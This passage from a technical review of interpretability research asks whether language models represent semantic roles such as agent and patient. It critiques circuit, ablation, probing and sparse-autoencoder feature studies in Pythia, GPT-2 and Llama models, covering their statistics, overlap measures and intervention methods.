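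Faithfulness is better evidence of concentration because it tests what the 200 connections can do without the others. The scores at the end of training were about 0.64 for Instrument and 0.78 for Location. That is substantial for less than 1% of the connections, but it leaves out about a fifth to a third of the model's performance. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) repeated its comparisons with the top 2.5% of connections, the top 5%, and the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85. By the 0.85 threshold, 200 connections would be too few for Instrument and Location.

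### Role or preposition?

A model could do this task without representing roles. "Office" often follows "to the", and "truck" is more likely after "with the", so a circuit that linked prepositions to likely nouns would produce the right answers. The researchers chose nouns that strongly suit one role and not the others, which makes this shortcut easier.

Aljaafari and colleagues replaced the prepositions with others that mark the same role, such as "using the" instead of "with the" or "near the" instead of "in the". The circuits' faithfulness hardly changed, rising by 0.02 for Instrument and falling by 0.05 for Location. The top 20 nodes' share of the score changed by less than 0.03.

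This shows that the circuits don't depend on one exact preposition. But "truck" is also a likely word after "using the", so a circuit that links prepositions to nouns could pass the test. The similar shares also don't show that the same nodes were important, because two circuits with no nodes in common could both have a share of 92%. The researchers planned to compare the nodes directly, but the preprint's table of results doesn't include that comparison.

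A stricter test would keep the preposition and change the role. "With" can introduce an instrument, as in "The courier opened the package with the" (knife), or a companion, as in "The courier had lunch with the" (manager), so the model has to use the verb to tell them apart. Kisako and colleagues did something similar for arithmetic. They gave models the same expression, such as 2 * 1 + 3, and asked them either to calculate the answer or to spell the expression out in words. The two tasks used different circuits, while calculating with digits and with number words used similar ones. This would be expected if circuits depend more on the task than on particular words, but no comparable result exists for the eight roles.

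Aljaafari and colleagues also checked whether the size and shape of a role's circuit depend on how common that role's prepositions are in Pythia's training data. They found no significant correlation, but with only eight roles, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so the check could have missed a fairly strong one.

### Overlap between roles and between models

The preprint reports consistently low overlap between the most important nodes for different roles, which the researchers take as evidence that each role has its own circuit. However, the lists of heads suggest more sharing between circuits. Heads 12.2 and 14.5 each appear in at least seven of the eight circuits, and all three heads for Goal are also among the four for Instrument.

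The MLPs also add to the overlap between circuits. The usual measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of nodes that two sets share by the number that appear in either. The diagrams for Path and Goal have 18 nodes each and must share at least 14, because each includes most of the MLPs, so their index is at least $14/22 = 0.64$. The circuits in the diagrams are therefore not separate, though the low figures in the preprint may come from a different cut-off.

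Running a circuit on another role's sentences would test more directly whether it is specific to one role. Kisako and colleagues did this across their tasks, because two circuits can share few connections and still support the same behaviour.

Between models, the overlap of the top 30 nodes ranged from 0.24 to 0.51.

| Models | Overlap of nodes | Overlap of connections |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M | 0.24 | 0.11 |
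| Pythia-14M and Pythia-1B | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-1B and Llama-1B | 0.51 | 0.14 |

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models reuse similar components but connect them differently. However, it is unclear what counts as "the same component" in two different models. Heads within a layer have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect head 12.2 of Pythia to correspond to head 12.2 of Llama. MLPs do have an order, since each layer has only one MLP.

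The formula compares the sets directly, presumably by matching nodes by number. If the top 30 nodes of two models both included the input, the output and the first 16 MLPs, but had no heads in common, the models would share 18 of 42 distinct nodes. That is an overlap of 0.43, close to the 0.42 reported for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Pythia-1B and Llama-1B both have 16 layers, which could help explain why they overlap the most despite coming from different families. The reported overlaps may therefore reflect the models' depth more than their handling of roles.

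### When the circuits appear in training

Aljaafari and colleagues used publicly released copies of the Pythia models, saved at many points during 143,000 steps of training, to find when each role's circuit became stable and when it became indispensable. They counted a circuit as stable once its top 20 nodes overlapped by at least 0.6 from one saved copy to the next, and as indispensable once ablating it caused a lasting drop in performance. They conclude that circuits stabilise before they become indispensable.

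| Model | Role | Indispensable from step | Stable from step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | Goal | 0 | 1,000 |
| Pythia-1B | Path | 64 | 1,000 |
| Pythia-1B | Source | 512 | 5,000 |
| Pythia-1B | Topic | 512 | 5,000 |
| Pythia-14M | Instrument | 0 | 2,000 |
| Pythia-14M | Location | 1,000 | 512 |
| Pythia-14M | Goal | 5,000 | 512 |
| Pythia-14M | Time | 71,000 | 512 |

The conclusion fits three of the four roles in the smallest model, but in Pythia-1B the order is reversed.

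The dates are also doubtful. At step 0 the model's weights are random, so no circuit can be indispensable for predicting "office". At the same step, the faithfulness of the Instrument circuit in Pythia-1B was about 2.45, which would mean that the circuit did far better than the full model. Faithfulness is a ratio whose denominator is the difference between the full model's performance and a baseline. That difference is close to zero in an untrained model, and Kisako and colleagues warn that small differences can inflate the score.

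The preprint also defines "indispensable" inconsistently. Its algorithm looks for the first step at which the full model outperforms $M(C)$, which elsewhere means the performance of the circuit alone. Taken literally, this would show that the circuit is incomplete, not that the model needs it.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) also studied Pythia-1B, along with ten training runs of Pythia-410M, in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They tested the models on pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and counted a pair as right only if the model preferred "is" for the first and "are" for the second. Up to step 512, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B got 99% right. It would be surprising if the model already relied on circuits for semantic roles when it couldn't yet match a verb to its subject, though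 predicting a noun after a preposition may be easier than agreement.

Their results also show that a model can change how it does a task long after it has learned to do it. In Pythia-1B, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried the subject's number to the verb early in training, but by step 18,000 head 13.7 had become the most important. None of the Pythia-410M runs had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end. The number of neurons needed at the subject generally fell over training.

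The stability criterion for role circuits could miss a change like this. If 16 of a circuit's top 20 nodes are MLPs, the input or the output, replacing all four heads would still leave an overlap of $16/24 = 0.67$, above the threshold of 0.6. The role circuits did keep changing. The Source circuit, for instance, gained head 3.7 between the middle and the end of training.

Aljaafari and colleagues also conclude that the circuits develop gradually. They looked for a step at which the top 20 nodes' share began to change at a different rate, but the results were very uncertain. For Path, the best estimate was step 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 128 to 128,000. An interval this wide is compatible with gradual change, but also with a sharp change that the measurements were too noisy to locate.

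### Roles in frozen models

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* has the advantage of including agents and patients (labelled "theme"). The researchers trained four small language models from scratch on Wikipedia text and tested them on QA-SRL, a dataset of questions about the roles in a sentence. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", the answer to "Who took a walk?" is "the dog". The model receives the question and then the sentence, and two linear classifiers mark where the answer begins and ends. The score is F1, which combines the share of marked words that belong to the answer with the share of the answer's words that are marked.

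The researchers compared three conditions. In one, they fine-tuned the entire model on the questions. In another, they froze its layers and trained only the classifiers and the token embeddings. The third was the same as the second, except that the frozen layers had random weights. They summarised the results as the share of the possible improvement that the frozen model achieved:

$$E = \frac{F1_{\text{frozen}} - F1_{\text{random}}}{F1_{\text{full}} - F1_{\text{random}}}.$$

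| Parameters, without embeddings | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers (F1, %) | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Frozen trained layers (F1, %) | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Full fine-tuning (F1, %) | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| $E$ | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The frozen layers helped at every size, so the models had learned something useful for these questions from ordinary language modelling. Larger models have higher frozen scores, but fine-tuning improves their results even more, so $E$ falls. This fall does not show that larger models contain less information about roles, or that the information is more widely spread.

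Much of the frozen models' advantage came from adapting the embeddings. In a stricter test, the researchers also froze the embeddings, except for that of one token that separates the question from the sentence. The advantage over random layers then fell from 18.6 points to 3.6 in the largest model and was no longer significant in the two smallest. This test may be too strict, since only one token's embedding could be trained to help the model adapt to an unfamiliar format. But it leaves only modest evidence that the frozen layers themselves contain roles in an easily readable form.

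The task also requires the model to find the edges of a phrase as well as identify its role. A question that begins with "where" already suggests a place, and the subject will often be the right answer to a question about agents.

### Does role information spread out as models grow?

The claim that semantic roles are spread across the model rests mainly on ablations. The researchers selected up to 20 MLP neurons in each layer whose activity differed between roles, and set them to zero. They then fine-tuned their own four models with those neurons zeroed, to test whether the models needed them to learn the task. In Pythia and GPT-2, they first trained classifiers on the frozen model and then removed the neurons. The table shows the change in F1, in percentage points, for the role in question.

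| Model | Agent neurons removed | Time neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| Own model, 0.4M | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Own model, 3.2M | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| Own model, 18.9M | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| Own model, 56.7M | +14.4 | −4.9 |
| Pythia-70M | −8.3 | not reported |
| Pythia-160M | −1.5 | not reported |
| Pythia-410M | +0.5 | −1.2 |
| GPT-2 Small | −9.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.8 | −3.9 |

In all three families, removing agent neurons does less damage in larger models. The pattern is more reliable in Pythia and GPT-2 because it holds over five repetitions there, and removing random neurons had almost no effect. The 14.4-point gain is weak evidence that agent neurons interfere with the task in larger models, because it comes from a single run in which the model scored only about 10% on agents before any neurons were removed.

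Time neurons do not follow the pattern. Their effect shows no trend in the researchers' own models, and it is greater in the larger GPT-2 model. This should not happen if larger models spread out their role information in general.

Even for agents, a smaller effect in a larger model does not necessarily mean that the information has spread. The researchers' own models range from 512 to 3,072 neurons in each MLP, so removing 20 neurons takes out 3.9% of a layer in the smallest model and 0.65% in the largest. If the number of agent neurons grew in proportion to the layer, removing 20 would do less damage in a larger model, even though agent neurons would make up the same share of the layer.

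Another experiment ablated whole attention and MLP layers one at a time and counted how many were needed to account for 80% of the total effect on agents.

| Model | Layers needed for 80% | All attention and MLP layers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own model, 0.4M | 2.3 | 4 | 58 |
| Own model, 3.2M | 4.7 | 8 | 58 |
| Own model, 18.9M | 6.3 | 12 | 53 |
| Own model, 56.7M | 7.3 | 16 | 46 |
| GPT-2 Small | 11.3 | 24 | 47 |
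| GPT-2 Medium | 21.3 | 48 | 44 |

The researchers interpret this as a shift from concentrated to distributed processing because larger models need more layers to reach 80%, but those layers are a smaller share of the model. If every layer mattered equally, reaching 80% would take 80% of the layers in a model of any size. By that standard, agent information is slightly more concentrated in the larger models.

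### A measure that could settle the question

The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Location and Time are the only roles whose components both studies tested, and only one study includes agents. More importantly, a role could depend on a few MLPs but involve thousands of neurons inside them. Counting nodes would then suggest that the role is concentrated, while removing 20 neurons per layer would suggest that it is distributed.

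The measure that Yao and colleagues used for agreement avoids much of this confusion. Let $G$ be how strongly the model prefers the right verb, measured as a difference in log probability. For a set of components $C$, they calculated

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G - G_{\text{other}}}.$$

Here $G_{\text{ablated}}$ is the preference after mean-ablating $C$, and $G_{\text{swapped}}$ is the preference after replacing the activations of $C$ with its activations on the other sentence in the pair. $G_{\text{other}}$ is the same preference measured when the model reads the other sentence. The researchers ranked neurons by estimated importance and counted how many they needed for both scores to reach 50%. Unlike the 89–92% figure, this count is based on the model's behaviour, and it would rise if important neurons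 were missing from the set.

In Pythia-1B at the end of training, a circuit of 18 neurons and head 13.7 had a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. Using all the MLP neurons at the same tokens and in the same layer range, about 6,000 times as many neurons, raised these scores only to 83% and 88%. The circuit worked about as well on examples from Wikipedia. A single direction in the head's values accounted for essentially all of the head's effect.

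The researchers chose some of these neurons by hand, and they don't claim that the circuit is complete, since head 15.2 and neurons at the preposition also carry some information about the subject's number. Even so, this is stronger evidence of concentration than anything yet reported for semantic roles. It comes from one of the models in which Aljaafari and colleagues searched for role circuits, but the heads that carry the subject's number are not among those named for the eight roles.

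But agreement is simpler than finding the agent, because the model only has to carry one property of the subject to the verb, whereas the agent depends on both the subject and the voice. One group of components could carry the subject, another the voice, and a much larger group could combine them. Applying Yao and colleagues' measure to the four tiger and panther sentences, with separate counts for these steps, could show whether only some of them rely on a few components.

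## Can a sparse feature be matched to agent or patient?

No study appears to have isolated a sparse feature for agent or patient that works across sentence constructions. Researchers have matched SAE features to related properties, such as the passive voice, grammatical case and the prominence of characters in a story. Their methods contain most of what a search for role features would need:

1. Write sentences in which role varies independently of voice, word order and the choice of nouns.
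2. Label each noun with its role.
3. Run the model and record every feature's activation at the labelled tokens.
4. Score how well each feature separates agents from patients.
5. Compare the best scores with what a search through thousands of features would produce by chance.
6. Test the remaining features on constructions and nouns that played no part in the search.

### A feature that fails on passives

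Precision is the share of tokens activating the feature that are agents, and recall is the share of agents that activate it. Both depend on what counts as active. The area under the curve (AUC) needs no such threshold. It is the chance that the feature is more active on a random agent than on a random patient, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(f_{\text{agent}} > f_{\text{patient}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(f_{\text{agent}} = f_{\text{patient}}).$$

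A feature scores 1 if it is always more active on agents, 0 if it is always more active on patients, and 0.5 if it does not distinguish them. Zhang and McCoy scored their features in a similar way, with word-position pairs as the ground truth.

Suppose that a search through active sentences finds a feature with the following activations. All the numbers are invented.

| Sentence | First noun | Second noun |
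|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther. | 3.1 (agent) | 0 (patient) |
| The panther punched the tiger. | 2.8 (agent) | 0 (patient) |
| The panther was punched by the tiger. | 2.8 (patient) | 0 (agent) |
| The tiger was punched by the panther. | 3.1 (patient) | 0 (agent) |

| Sentences scored | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active only | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Active and passive | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
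| Passive only | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

This looks like a perfect agent feature on the active sentences, but the passives show that it responds to the subject or to the first noun. A researcher could find out which by testing "Beside the panther, the tiger slept", where the first noun isn't the subject.

Even a thousand active sentences, each with a different pair of animals, would not have exposed the mistake, because the AUC would still have been 1.

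### Where a role feature could be active

A left-to-right model has not yet received the verb at the first noun, so a feature has the same value there for a given animal in the active and the passive. If every animal appears equally often as agent and as patient, every feature must have an AUC of exactly 0.5 at the first noun.

Including first nouns in the test therefore makes a good feature look worse. Suppose a feature is active on every second noun that is an agent, and nowhere else. Its only errors are missing the agents that come first, which a left-to-right model cannot avoid. Over all eight nouns in the table, its recall is 50% and its AUC is 0.75, but on second nouns alone, its recall is 100% and its AUC is 1.

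In these four sentences, the second noun is the agent exactly when it follows "by the", so a feature for nouns after "by" would also get a perfect score. Other constructions can distinguish that feature from one for agents.

| Sentence | Role of the tiger | Directly after "by the"? |
|---|---|---|
| The panther was punched by the tiger. | agent | yes |
| The panther was sleeping by the tiger. | neither | yes |
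| The animal that punched the panther was the tiger. | agent | no |
| The animal that the panther punched was the tiger. | patient | no |

An agent feature should be active at "tiger" in the first and third sentences, and a "by" feature in the first and second. The last two sentences are especially useful because "was the" comes before "tiger" in both.

A feature at the verb could indicate whether the preceding noun is the agent. In the tiger and panther sentences, this can't be separated from indicating voice, because the preceding noun is the agent only when the sentence is active. A sentence like "The window broke" is active, but its subject undergoes the event, so it would show whether the feature tracks the noun's role or the voice.

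A general agent feature would be active at the full stop in all four sentences, so a useful feature there has to include the word, as in "tiger as agent", or its position, as in "the first noun is the agent". The position feature would again be the same as a feature for the active voice. A researcher looking for one feature that covers all agents should therefore look at the second noun or later nouns, and expect features for word-role pairs at the full stop.

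### Searching thousands of features

Even useless features can score well if there are enough of them. With 50 agents and 50 patients, the AUC of a feature that is pure noise has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{101}{12 \times 50 \times 50}} \approx 0.058.$$

The best of 16,384 independent noise features would typically have an AUC of about 0.73, which is about four standard deviations above 0.5. Real features are often inactive on most tokens, and the resulting ties make their scores vary less. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a typical SAE at hundreds of thousands to millions of features, which would further raise the best score expected by chance.

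The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of features. For 16,384 features, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.000003. This can be too strict when many features are nearly copies of each other. Researchers can instead shuffle the role labels, repeat the whole search and record the best score. Doing this many times shows what best scores to expect by chance.

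Testing the feature on new sentences is another check, since a feature that did well by luck will fall back to about 0.5. None of these checks would catch the subject feature in the example above, because its perfect score on active sentences isn't luck. Catching it requires a construction in which subject and agent differ.

### The categories in LinguaLens

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) matched SAE features to 145 linguistic categories, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, across all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. For each category they collected 50 pairs of sentences, each pairing a sentence that has the property with a minimally edited version that lacks it. They wrote five pairs by hand, generated the rest with language models and then edited them.

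To score a feature, they decided for each sentence whether the feature was on or off. Let $n_+$ be the number of pairs in which it is on only for the sentence with the property, $n_{\text{both}}$ the number in which it is on for both sentences, and $n_{\text{neither}}$ the number in which it is on for neither. The scores are

$$\text{PS} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_{\text{neither}}}, \qquad \text{PN} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_{\text{both}}}.$$

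PS, the probability of sufficiency, measures how often adding the property turns the feature on when it was off. PN, the probability of necessity, measures how often removing the property turns it off. Jing and colleagues rank features by the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

$$\text{FRC} = \frac{2 n_+}{2 n_+ + n_{\text{both}} + n_{\text{neither}}}.$$

This formula leaves out pairs in which the feature is on only for the sentence without the property. So a feature that is on only for the passive in 10 pairs, and only for the active in the other 40, would get a perfect score of 1 as a passive feature. An earlier filter wouldn't remove it, because that filter uses the absolute value of the average difference between the two sentences. AUC would penalise the feature.

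GPT-4o judged from the activations of the best-ranked features whether they really represented the category. Three linguists reviewed 290 of its judgements and agreed with 279. But the linguists saw the same activation patterns as GPT-4o, so both could have misjudged the same features.

The selected features had an average FRC of 0.82 for English syntax and 0.78 for English semantics. Jing and colleagues do not describe correcting for the number of features they searched. If features switched on at random in half of all sentences, about 3 in 100,000 would still score at least 0.8 on 50 pairs. The true figure is probably lower, because the two sentences in a pair share most of their words, so a feature will usually be on for both or neither.

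Jing and colleagues' tests with similar constructions are stronger evidence. The feature for intransitive verbs, such as "sleep", was active in 74 of 80 sentences with such verbs. It was active in none of the 80 sentences for each of four other kinds of verb, including transitive ones. The features for the past tense and for contrast did equally well on their own controls. Chance can't explain these results, but Jing and colleagues report them for only three categories.

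### What LinguaLens has on roles

None of the 145 categories is agent or patient. The agentive suffix in "teacher" has a similar name, but the word keeps that suffix even when the teacher is the patient, as in "Somebody punched the teacher." Another category is the direct object, which Jing and colleagues define as the noun phrase that receives the verb's action. That definition also fits the patient, and in active sentences the two are usually the same noun phrase.

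The passive is the most relevant category, but its pairs can't isolate roles. Jing and colleagues require each edit to preserve the argument structure, including who did what to whom. Yet their example of removing a passive is to replace "is eaten" with "eats". This edit turns "The fish is eaten" into "The fish eats", which changes the fish from patient to agent. A feature that separates such pairs could be responding to either the voice or the subject's role. If the edit instead produced "The cat eats the fish", the roles would stay the same within each pair, so we couldn't use the scores to tell whether a feature responds to them.

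In a separate test on 50 English sentences, features for the passive voice are among the most active in layers 0 to 2 of the model. This early in the network, they may well respond to the wording, such as "was" before a participle.

The dataset contains material for a better test. Besides the passive, it covers English middle verbs, as in "The book reads easily", and Chinese sentences whose subject is the patient. The subject undergoes the action in all of these, but the grammar differs. A feature active in all of them but inactive in ordinary active sentences would be a good candidate for "the subject is the patient". Jing and colleagues compared corresponding categories in English and Chinese, but their published results don't include this test.

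### Case, number and gender across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features that respond to the same grammatical property in many languages. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and of Aya 23, a model built for 23 languages. For each combination of property and language, they trained a linear probe and selected the 32 features that most influenced its output.

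Up to half of these features were the same across languages, depending on the property. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Removing the features shared by at least two languages lowered the Llama probes' performance to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 67%. Since Llama 3 learned mainly from English text, these results are good evidence that a feature can represent something more abstract than the wording of one language.

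Case is the property closest to semantic roles. In German, "Der Tiger schlug den Panther" and "Den Panther schlug der Tiger" both mean that the tiger hit the panther. The tiger is in the nominative in both, so a nominative feature would activate on "Tiger" in both sentences, whereas a first-noun feature would not. But in the passive "Der Panther wurde vom Tiger geschlagen" ("The panther was hit by the tiger"), the panther is in the nominative although it is the patient. A nominative feature is therefore still a subject feature, whether the subject is agent or patient.

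The probes also can't show which noun a feature applies to. Brinkmann and colleagues added up the activations of all the tokens in a sentence before training the probes, so a probe for the nominative detects only whether the sentence contains one. Nearly every sentence about an action has an agent, so a search for agent features needs labels for individual tokens.

Their results also show that properties that occur together can share features. On average, two different properties shared 13.9% of their multilingual features, but singular and masculine shared 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues point to words such as the French "il", which is both singular and masculine. Agents tend to be subjects, living things and the first noun in the sentence, so features for agents may also overlap with features for those properties.

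### Training a feature to represent a role

An SAE trained without labels may not have a feature for the property a researcher is looking for. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) address this by choosing in advance what some features should represent. They tested the method on GPT-2 with questions about invented people, reserving six features for relations such as birth city and university and leaving 10,000 others unassigned.

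The SAE first trains in the usual way, to reconstruct activations with few active features. A second phase adds several terms to the loss. The most important one rewards the SAE for activating the right reserved feature more than the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(z_{c'})},$$

where $z_c$ is the activation of the feature reserved for the right relation. Another term penalises correlations between reserved and free features, so that information about a relation doesn't leak into the free ones. A further term trains a small classifier to predict the answer from the reserved features alone.

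The match between features and relations held for question wordings that the SAE had not seen in training. Yang and colleagues also compared the result with an ordinary SAE using the mutual information gap, which measures how much more information the most informative feature carries about a relation than the second most informative one. The ordinary SAE's gap was 0.000 for all six relations, so the paper reports improvements of up to infinity, which come from dividing by zero. Two equally informative features for the same relation would also produce this gap, so a zero gap doesn't mean that the ordinary SAE missed the relations.

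The method could reserve features for agent and patient in the same way. But the alignment term is the loss of an ordinary classifier, so a good match would be about as informative as a successful probe. If all the training sentences were active, the "agent" feature could end up detecting subjects. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match comes from the training and need not reflect how the model organises the information. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the relation questions first, which makes the relations easier to find than in an ordinary model.

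### Agency in stories

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) identifies features for "agency", which it rates from 1 to 5 by how prominent the characters in a text are and how actively they experience and respond to events. A story in which the tiger punches the panther would get about the same score as one in which the panther punches the tiger, so the features don't track who acts on whom.

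The study is still a useful example of large-scale matching. Liu and colleagues had language models rate 13,530 short texts for agency, the sequence of events and the portrayal of a world, then averaged the ratings into a score for how narrative each text is. They kept every feature whose average activation had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with this score, which left 2,529 features in Gemma-2-2B. They assigned each feature to the rating it correlated with most, which gave 1,016 agency features. They then tested the selected features as a group on a separate set of 394 texts rated by people.

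With so many texts, a correlation of 0.5 is practically impossible by chance, but it can easily come from something else that differs between stories and other texts. One Gemma feature with a correlation of 0.86 is labeled "punctuation and sentence endings", and the correlation may arise because stories have shorter sentences. Nearly identical punctuation labels also appear under agency, events and world. A large sample makes a search for agents more reliable only if the sentences also separate agents from everything that tends to accompany them.

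### Splitting and absorption

A search for a single matching feature could fail even if the model represents roles. Yang and colleagues note that ordinary SAEs often spread one concept over several features and mix several concepts in one. Suppose an SAE has no general agent feature but has separate features for human, animal and machine agents. If each is active on a different third of the agents and never on patients, each has a precision of 100%, a recall of 33% and an AUC of 0.67. That is lower than the 0.73 that the best of 16,384 noise features would reach on a small sample. The three features added together would have an AUC of 1.

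Searching for combinations of features, the obvious remedy, makes chance matches much more likely, because an SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million possible pairs. A narrow feature's unusually high precision is a better clue, if the sample contains enough agents of the relevant kind.

A general feature can also exist but have gaps, which researchers call absorption. Suppose the activation at "burglar" contains one direction for the word, $d_{\text{burglar}}$, and another for its role, $d_{\text{agent}}$, both of length one and at right angles. An SAE with a feature for each direction can reconstruct the sum with two activations of 1, for which the sparsity penalty is 2. It could also learn a single feature in the combined direction:

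$$d_{\text{burglar}} + d_{\text{agent}} = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{d_{\text{burglar}} + d_{\text{agent}}}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The reconstruction is the same, but the penalty is only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If burglars in the training text are nearly always agents, the combined feature gives a lower penalty overall, and the general agent feature does not activate at "burglar". This gap would not show in the agent feature's list of examples, but reporting recall separately for each noun would reveal it, which is another reason to vary the nouns.

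If the model represents roles by binding them to words, word-specific features may be the best an SAE can find at the end of a sentence. An SAE's features also may not be the model's own units, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* points out that no clear mathematical definition settles whether they are. Failing to find an agent feature would therefore be weak evidence that the model has no representation of agents.

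### Labels written from examples

Many SAE features already have public labels, which a researcher could search for "agent". Language models write most of these labels. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes two common methods. In one, the labelling model receives the five passages that activate a feature most, along with the activation at each token. In the other, it receives the top 20 passages with the active words marked, and has to say what they have in common.

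For a subject feature, those passages could easily all be active sentences. If 5% of a feature's strong examples were passive, five examples drawn at random would include no passive 77% of the time, and 20 would include none 36% of the time. The label "the one who performs the action" would then fit every passage the labelling model saw.

The usual scores would not reveal the error. In one common test, a second model receives the label and decides which passages match it. Some of the passages activate the feature, and the others come from random text. If a feature for subjects were labeled as a feature for agents, the label would still score well as long as most of the subjects were agents. To reveal the error, the test would have to deliberately include passives, where the label should give wrong predictions of when the feature activates.

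Free-text labels can also suggest more meaning than a feature has. Boggust and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to the number 54 but is labeled "a year, time, or numeric reference frequently associated with events". They propose a more formal language with building blocks for exact strings, forms of a word and words from one topic. These can be combined into sequences or limited to a context. Descriptions in this language were about as accurate as free text, and were shorter and more consistent.

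Boggust and colleagues developed the language by surveying thousands of features and extended it until it could describe everything they examined, yet it has no building block for semantic roles. This suggests that obvious role features are rare in public SAEs, but only weakly, because the language can describe some role features without mentioning roles. If a feature responded to agents in passive sentences, for example, nearly all its examples would contain "by" before a noun, and the language can describe that pattern without mentioning agents.

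## Does a matched feature affect what the model does?

Suppose a search had found a feature that fires on agents in both active and passive sentences. As with a probe, a good match would not show that the model uses the feature when it names the animal that threw the punch. To find out, a researcher has to change the feature's activation and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing one feature

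With $d_n$ as the direction of feature $n$ and $f_n$ as its activation, the usual interventions all add a multiple of the direction to the activation vector $x$,

$$x' = x + \delta\, d_n,$$

and differ only in the choice of $\delta$.

| Intervention | $\delta$ |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $-f_n$ |
| Mean ablation | $\bar{f}_n - f_n$ |
| Setting the feature to a value $c$ | $c - f_n$ |
| Swapping in its value from another input | $f_n^{\text{other}} - f_n$ |
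| Steering with strength $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |

Suppose an invented feature for "tiger as agent" has an activation of 3 at the end of "The tiger punched the panther" and 0 at the end of "The panther punched the tiger". Zero ablation changes only the first sentence, so it can't show what the feature would do in the second. Swapping the two values tests both sentences. Steering with a strength of 3 adds 3 to both activations, which raises the first to 6, possibly higher than ordinary text ever produces.

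The formula leaves the SAE's error in place. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, contrast this with running the model on the SAE's edited reconstruction. With $\hat{x}$ as the reconstruction and $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$ as the error, the two options are

$$x'_{\text{error kept}} = \hat{x} + \delta\, d_n + \varepsilon = x + \delta\, d_n, \qquad x'_{\text{reconstruction}} = \hat{x} + \delta\, d_n.$$

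Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the normal model, 2.2 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and 2.0 when the feature is also ablated. Comparing 2.0 with 3.0 would attribute an effect of 1.0 to the feature, although 0.8 of it comes from the reconstruction. Comparing 2.0 with 2.2 is fairer, but it measures the feature in a model that has already lost whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Keeping the SAE's reconstruction error in the activations while ablating the feature avoids both problems.

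An edited activation may not resemble one the model would normally produce. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend using replacement values that occur naturally, comparing the results with those of other edits of the same size, and checking for effects on unrelated behaviour.

### A counter that did not count

An early experiment found features that closely matched a property but had no visible effect. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on artificial languages. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, so "+ 3" still needs one more expression. They found an SAE feature that was active exactly when one more expression was needed.

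The researchers set this feature to its highest observed value, to zero and to the negative of the highest value. In four examples that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the model produced the right number at every setting. They also varied a feature that was active only on adjectives in a simplified version of English, but this hardly changed the mix of parts of speech in the generated sentences.

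Every run used the SAE's reconstruction, whatever the feature was set to, so reconstruction error alone can't explain why the settings gave the same result. The model may have stored the same count in several features, in which case changing one would make little difference. The experiment therefore shows that these features did not control the output by themselves, but not whether they contributed to it.

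### When association predicts effect

The scores used to match features to roles all measure association, because they compare a feature's activation with a label across ordinary sentences. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines when such scores can predict the effect of an intervention.

Let $F(x)$ be the log probability of the right answer when the activation is $x$, and let $\Delta(x)$ be the change that the intervention makes to $x$. For small changes, the average effect over a set of prompts is approximately

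$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x)^{\top} \nabla F(x)\right],$$

which is what attribution patching estimates. Guo and colleagues prove that the observed activations and answers do not in general determine this number. Suppose three prompts produce the activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the outputs are 1, 2 and 3. The output could be $x_1$, but it could equally be $x_1 + 100\,x_2$. Raising the second coordinate by 1 would have no effect in one case and an effect of 100 in the other, and no statistic computed from the three prompts can tell which is right.

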